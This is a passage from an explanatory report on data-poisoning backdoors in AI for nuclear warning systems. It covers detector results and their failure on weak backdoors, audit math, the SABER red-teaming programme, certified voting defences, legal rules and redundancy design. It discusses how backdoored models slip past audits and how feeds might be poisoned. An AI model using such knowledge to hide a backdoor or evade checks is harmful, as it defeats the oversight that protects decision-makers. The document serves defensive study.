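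High scores in the contests could also be misleading. In one round on language models, NIST included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score only slightly. Still, an attacker may be content with a weak backdoor. One that works 40% of the time will work at least once in five independent attempts with a probability of

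1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

False alarms were another persistent problem. A clean model can learn a shortcut by accident, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass, and a detector may wrongly flag this as a planted backdoor. An adversary could also exploit the shortcut, so a nuclear user would have reason to investigate the alarm even if nobody had tampered with the data.

A different test detected backdoors as they became active. The evaluators recorded the internal signals of 40 language models with a backdoor active and inactive, then calculated the difference between the two averages. They scored new inputs by how closely the model's signals matched that difference. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median result was 0.993. The signal usually appeared within the first few layers, before the model produced any bad output. But the evaluators already knew each trigger and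 used it to collect their examples, whereas a real defender would have to find the trigger first.

Reese and colleagues also report that no current method is certain to remove a backdoor. Further training and pruning reduce its effect but may leave part of it behind. If an audit finds a backdoor in a nuclear system, replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it.

### What a passed audit is worth

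In the earlier crisis example, a 5% chance of a backdoor lowered the probability that an alarm was real from 50% to 8%. Suppose an auditor now tests the model with a method that catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If the model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

With the same million moments as before, the chance that an alarm is real becomes

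990 / (990 + 2,310 + 997) ≈ 23%

where 2,310 is the number of false alarms an adversary triggers and 997 is the number of ordinary ones. The audit has nearly tripled the value of the alarm, but has not restored it to 50%. If the detector is no better than guessing, as in the worst TrojAI result, the figure stays at 8% and the certificate on the wall is worthless.

### SABER and tests in the field

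Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under controlled conditions. *SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states that the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to test such AI by building a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses.

According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the AI red-teaming programme is due to run for about two years, starting with self-driving ground vehicles and then repeating the exercises with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages it, told the magazine that defenders have focused too much on the model. He wants the team to examine the sensors, communication links and data pipeline as well. That would suit warning systems, where an attacker might find it easier to corrupt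 a feed that later supplies training data than to reach the dataset itself.

SABER does not appear to have published any results yet. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, mainly for attacks in the physical world. Such attacks could show whether a painted panel fools the camera on a muddy vehicle. They are less likely to uncover a backdoor, because a red team that does not know the trigger would have to guess it.

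### A guarantee from 1,000 votes

Filters and audits can miss poisoned data. A certified defence limits the effect that a given amount of poisoned data can have, even if nobody finds it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved such a limit for classification models.

One defense divides the training data into separate slices, for example 1,000, and trains one model on each. Each model votes on the label for a new picture, and the method picks the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice using only that example's content, so planting one example cannot move others to different slices. Each planted example therefore enters one slice and can change at most one vote.

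Suppose 700 models vote "launcher" and 300 vote "lorry". In the worst case, each planted example takes one vote from "launcher" and gives it to "lorry". After k of them, "launcher" still wins if

700 − k > 300 + k

which is true for every k below 200. No 199 inserted examples can change the answer, however cleverly the attacker designs them. The 200th could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different slice. The same vote therefore withstands only 99 alterations.

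If the training data already contains up to 199 planted examples, a 700–300 vote shows that the ensemble would have given the same answer without them, even for a picture that contains a trigger. The answer can still be wrong, though. If analysts everywhere have labelled a decoy as a launcher, all 1,000 models may learn the same mistake.

This method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on three public collections show how large the loss can be. The last column gives the number of planted or deleted examples at which half the test pictures still had a correct, guaranteed answer.

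| Pictures | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Everyday objects | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Digits are easy to recognize, so a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. For harder pictures, splitting the training data into more slices can weaken the guarantee as well as the accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree and the winning margin in their vote shrinks. The Dutch collection of 1,456 military pictures would give 50 models only about 29 pictures each.

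The guarantee is also pessimistic, since it assumes that one planted example is enough to flip a model's vote. Souly and colleagues needed far more than that to plant a backdoor. If each model required about 250, an attacker would have to plant

200 × 250 = 50,000

examples in the right slices to overturn the 700–300 vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces part of this pessimism with calculation, using the models' internal details to work out how much damage changed labels could really do.

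### Why the vote does not transfer easily to language models

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that this breaks the simple voting guarantee. A vote on the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed, but poison that changes the second token can change every token after it. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but 1,000 models may write 1,000 slightly different answers, so that none wins by a useful margin.

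Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between guaranteeing that an attacker cannot change any token of the answer and guaranteeing that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. The first guarantee is very hard to obtain. With 20 models and a simple vote, they could guarantee an average of only about six tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine poisoned examples.

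They did much better when the model had to choose a software tool from a fixed list of 150. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a small language model on each to form an ensemble. For the typical request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples to change the ensemble's choice. The ensemble chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same small model before fine-tuning.

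Training the 500 small models took less than two hours on a single processor, but querying them all one after another took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them on 500 processors would remove the delay but would be expensive. Fine-tuning only the last few layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy dropped to 54%.

All 500 models also started from the same base model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone had poisoned the base model's pretraining data, all 500 could have the same backdoor. Pretraining each model on a separate slice of the data would avoid this, but the models would be tiny. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model into 1,000 slices leaves 260 million for each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the original size and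 far too small to analyse an intelligence report.

### What American law requires

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to include them in its contracts. These must cover supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, along with insider threats. The act also requires a department-wide policy on securing AI throughout its life, and restricts the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

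Such requirements are more useful if the supplier must provide something the buyer can check, because a supplier can easily promise to manage the risk of poisoning. That could include a signed list of training sources, the name of the base model and permission to run tests on the parameters. Companies that regard their training data as a trade secret are likely to resist listing their sources.

Congress has set stricter rules for nuclear systems before. In December 2017, it barred the Pentagon from relying on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE for nuclear deterrence, including command and control. It passed a wider ban on government purchases the next year. Lawmakers could similarly require full provenance records for any model that contributes to a nuclear warning, without waiting until less critical systems, such as office chatbots, can meet the same standard.

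The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a separate programme called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance to prevent anyone from subverting the weapons or the equipment used to design, produce and test them. That aim would seem to cover a model that inspects warhead parts, along with the model's training pictures. The programme does not cover the military's satellites, radars or intelligence software, where poisoned data could do more to cause a false warning.

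NC3 still has no common standard for assessing the risks of AI. The closest thing is a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, which called on Strategic Command, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and Pentagon policy offices to write one. The memo concentrates on automation bias, hallucinations and software vulnerabilities. A framework limited to those risks would miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model would perform well in all of those tests, so the framework should also cover who could change the training data.

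### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees urged limits on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used such models for tasks like customer assistance and programming. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

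The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the report with the House's select committee on China, compares the models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying the equipment after an official warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee thinks models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into another product. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in the models' behaviour and security, which is consistent with the TrojAI results.

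Hashes are little help in tracing models, because a hash identifies only an exact copy of a model's parameter file, and even brief fine-tuning changes the hash. A ban would depend on suppliers' honesty about where their models came from, so finding out which models are in use, as the chairs called for, has to come first.

Excluding these models from nuclear systems is sensible, because a Chinese developer could face pressure from its government to plant a backdoor and the audits are too weak to rule one out. But the foreword to the report is mostly about commercial dependence and the models' hacking abilities. A ban could also lead a nuclear command to replace an open model with a closed one that it cannot inspect. A buyer can run weight analysis and trigger inversion on an open model, but many American suppliers offer only access to a model on their own servers.

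A developer's nationality is a poor guide to what shaped its model. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms of training their models on billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies alleged copying, not poisoning. If they are right, a Chinese model and an American one may share faults passed from one to the other, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

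### Choosing controls for nuclear systems

A model that classifies sensor tracks as "missile" or "no missile" is the best candidate for strong protection against poisoning. It has only a few possible labels, its owner controls most of the data, and a vote among several versions of the model can take a fraction of a second.

Redundant models give the owner a way to survive one corrupted dataset, but the number of models matters. With two, the owner has to choose a rule for disagreements. If either model can raise an alarm, an attacker who corrupts one can cause a false warning. If both must agree, the same attacker can hide a missile. With three models and a majority vote, corrupting one is not enough to do either. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each model's data, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least two is

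3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The three models need separate data, and how the owner divides the data also matters. Levine and Feizi's formula in effect scatters examples across the slices at random. That works against an attacker who plants a few examples, but not against a bad supplier. Suppose one contractor provides a tenth of a dataset of 100,000 records. If the owner divides the dataset into 1,000 slices, each will contain about ten of that contractor's records, so all 1,000 models could be corrupt.

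Dividing the data by supplier avoids this. If seven suppliers each provide the data for one model and the vote is 5 to 2, one corrupt supplier can only narrow it to 4 to 3, but two could reverse the result. The suppliers would have to be as independent of each other as the two detectors in the crisis example. The main obstacle is that rare events provide little data to divide. If only 40 relevant tests exist, seven models would average fewer than six each, and the owner might do better with three models or with hand-written rules.

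The model's owner should hold new data for a period before training on it. The delay gives analysts time to expose a decoy or catch a false reading by comparing it with readings from other sensors. Similarly, a day's wait would let Wikipedia's editors catch most bad edits. The drawback is that the model would learn about a new missile later. In an emergency, a commander could add a hand-written rule for the new missile instead of training the model on unchecked records.

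The owner should also keep signed copies of each dataset and a tested older model, as the 2023 exercise suggested, and store them where the people who maintain the current version cannot edit them. Otherwise an insider could poison the backups along with the current version.

Large language models are much harder to protect. Nobody can list everything they learned from, the guarantees cover only a few tokens of free text, and the best backdoor detectors have not been proven on models of that size. For now, a nuclear command could reasonably use them to find documents or suggest questions if an analyst then checks the original records, but it has no good basis for letting them judge whether an attack is under way.
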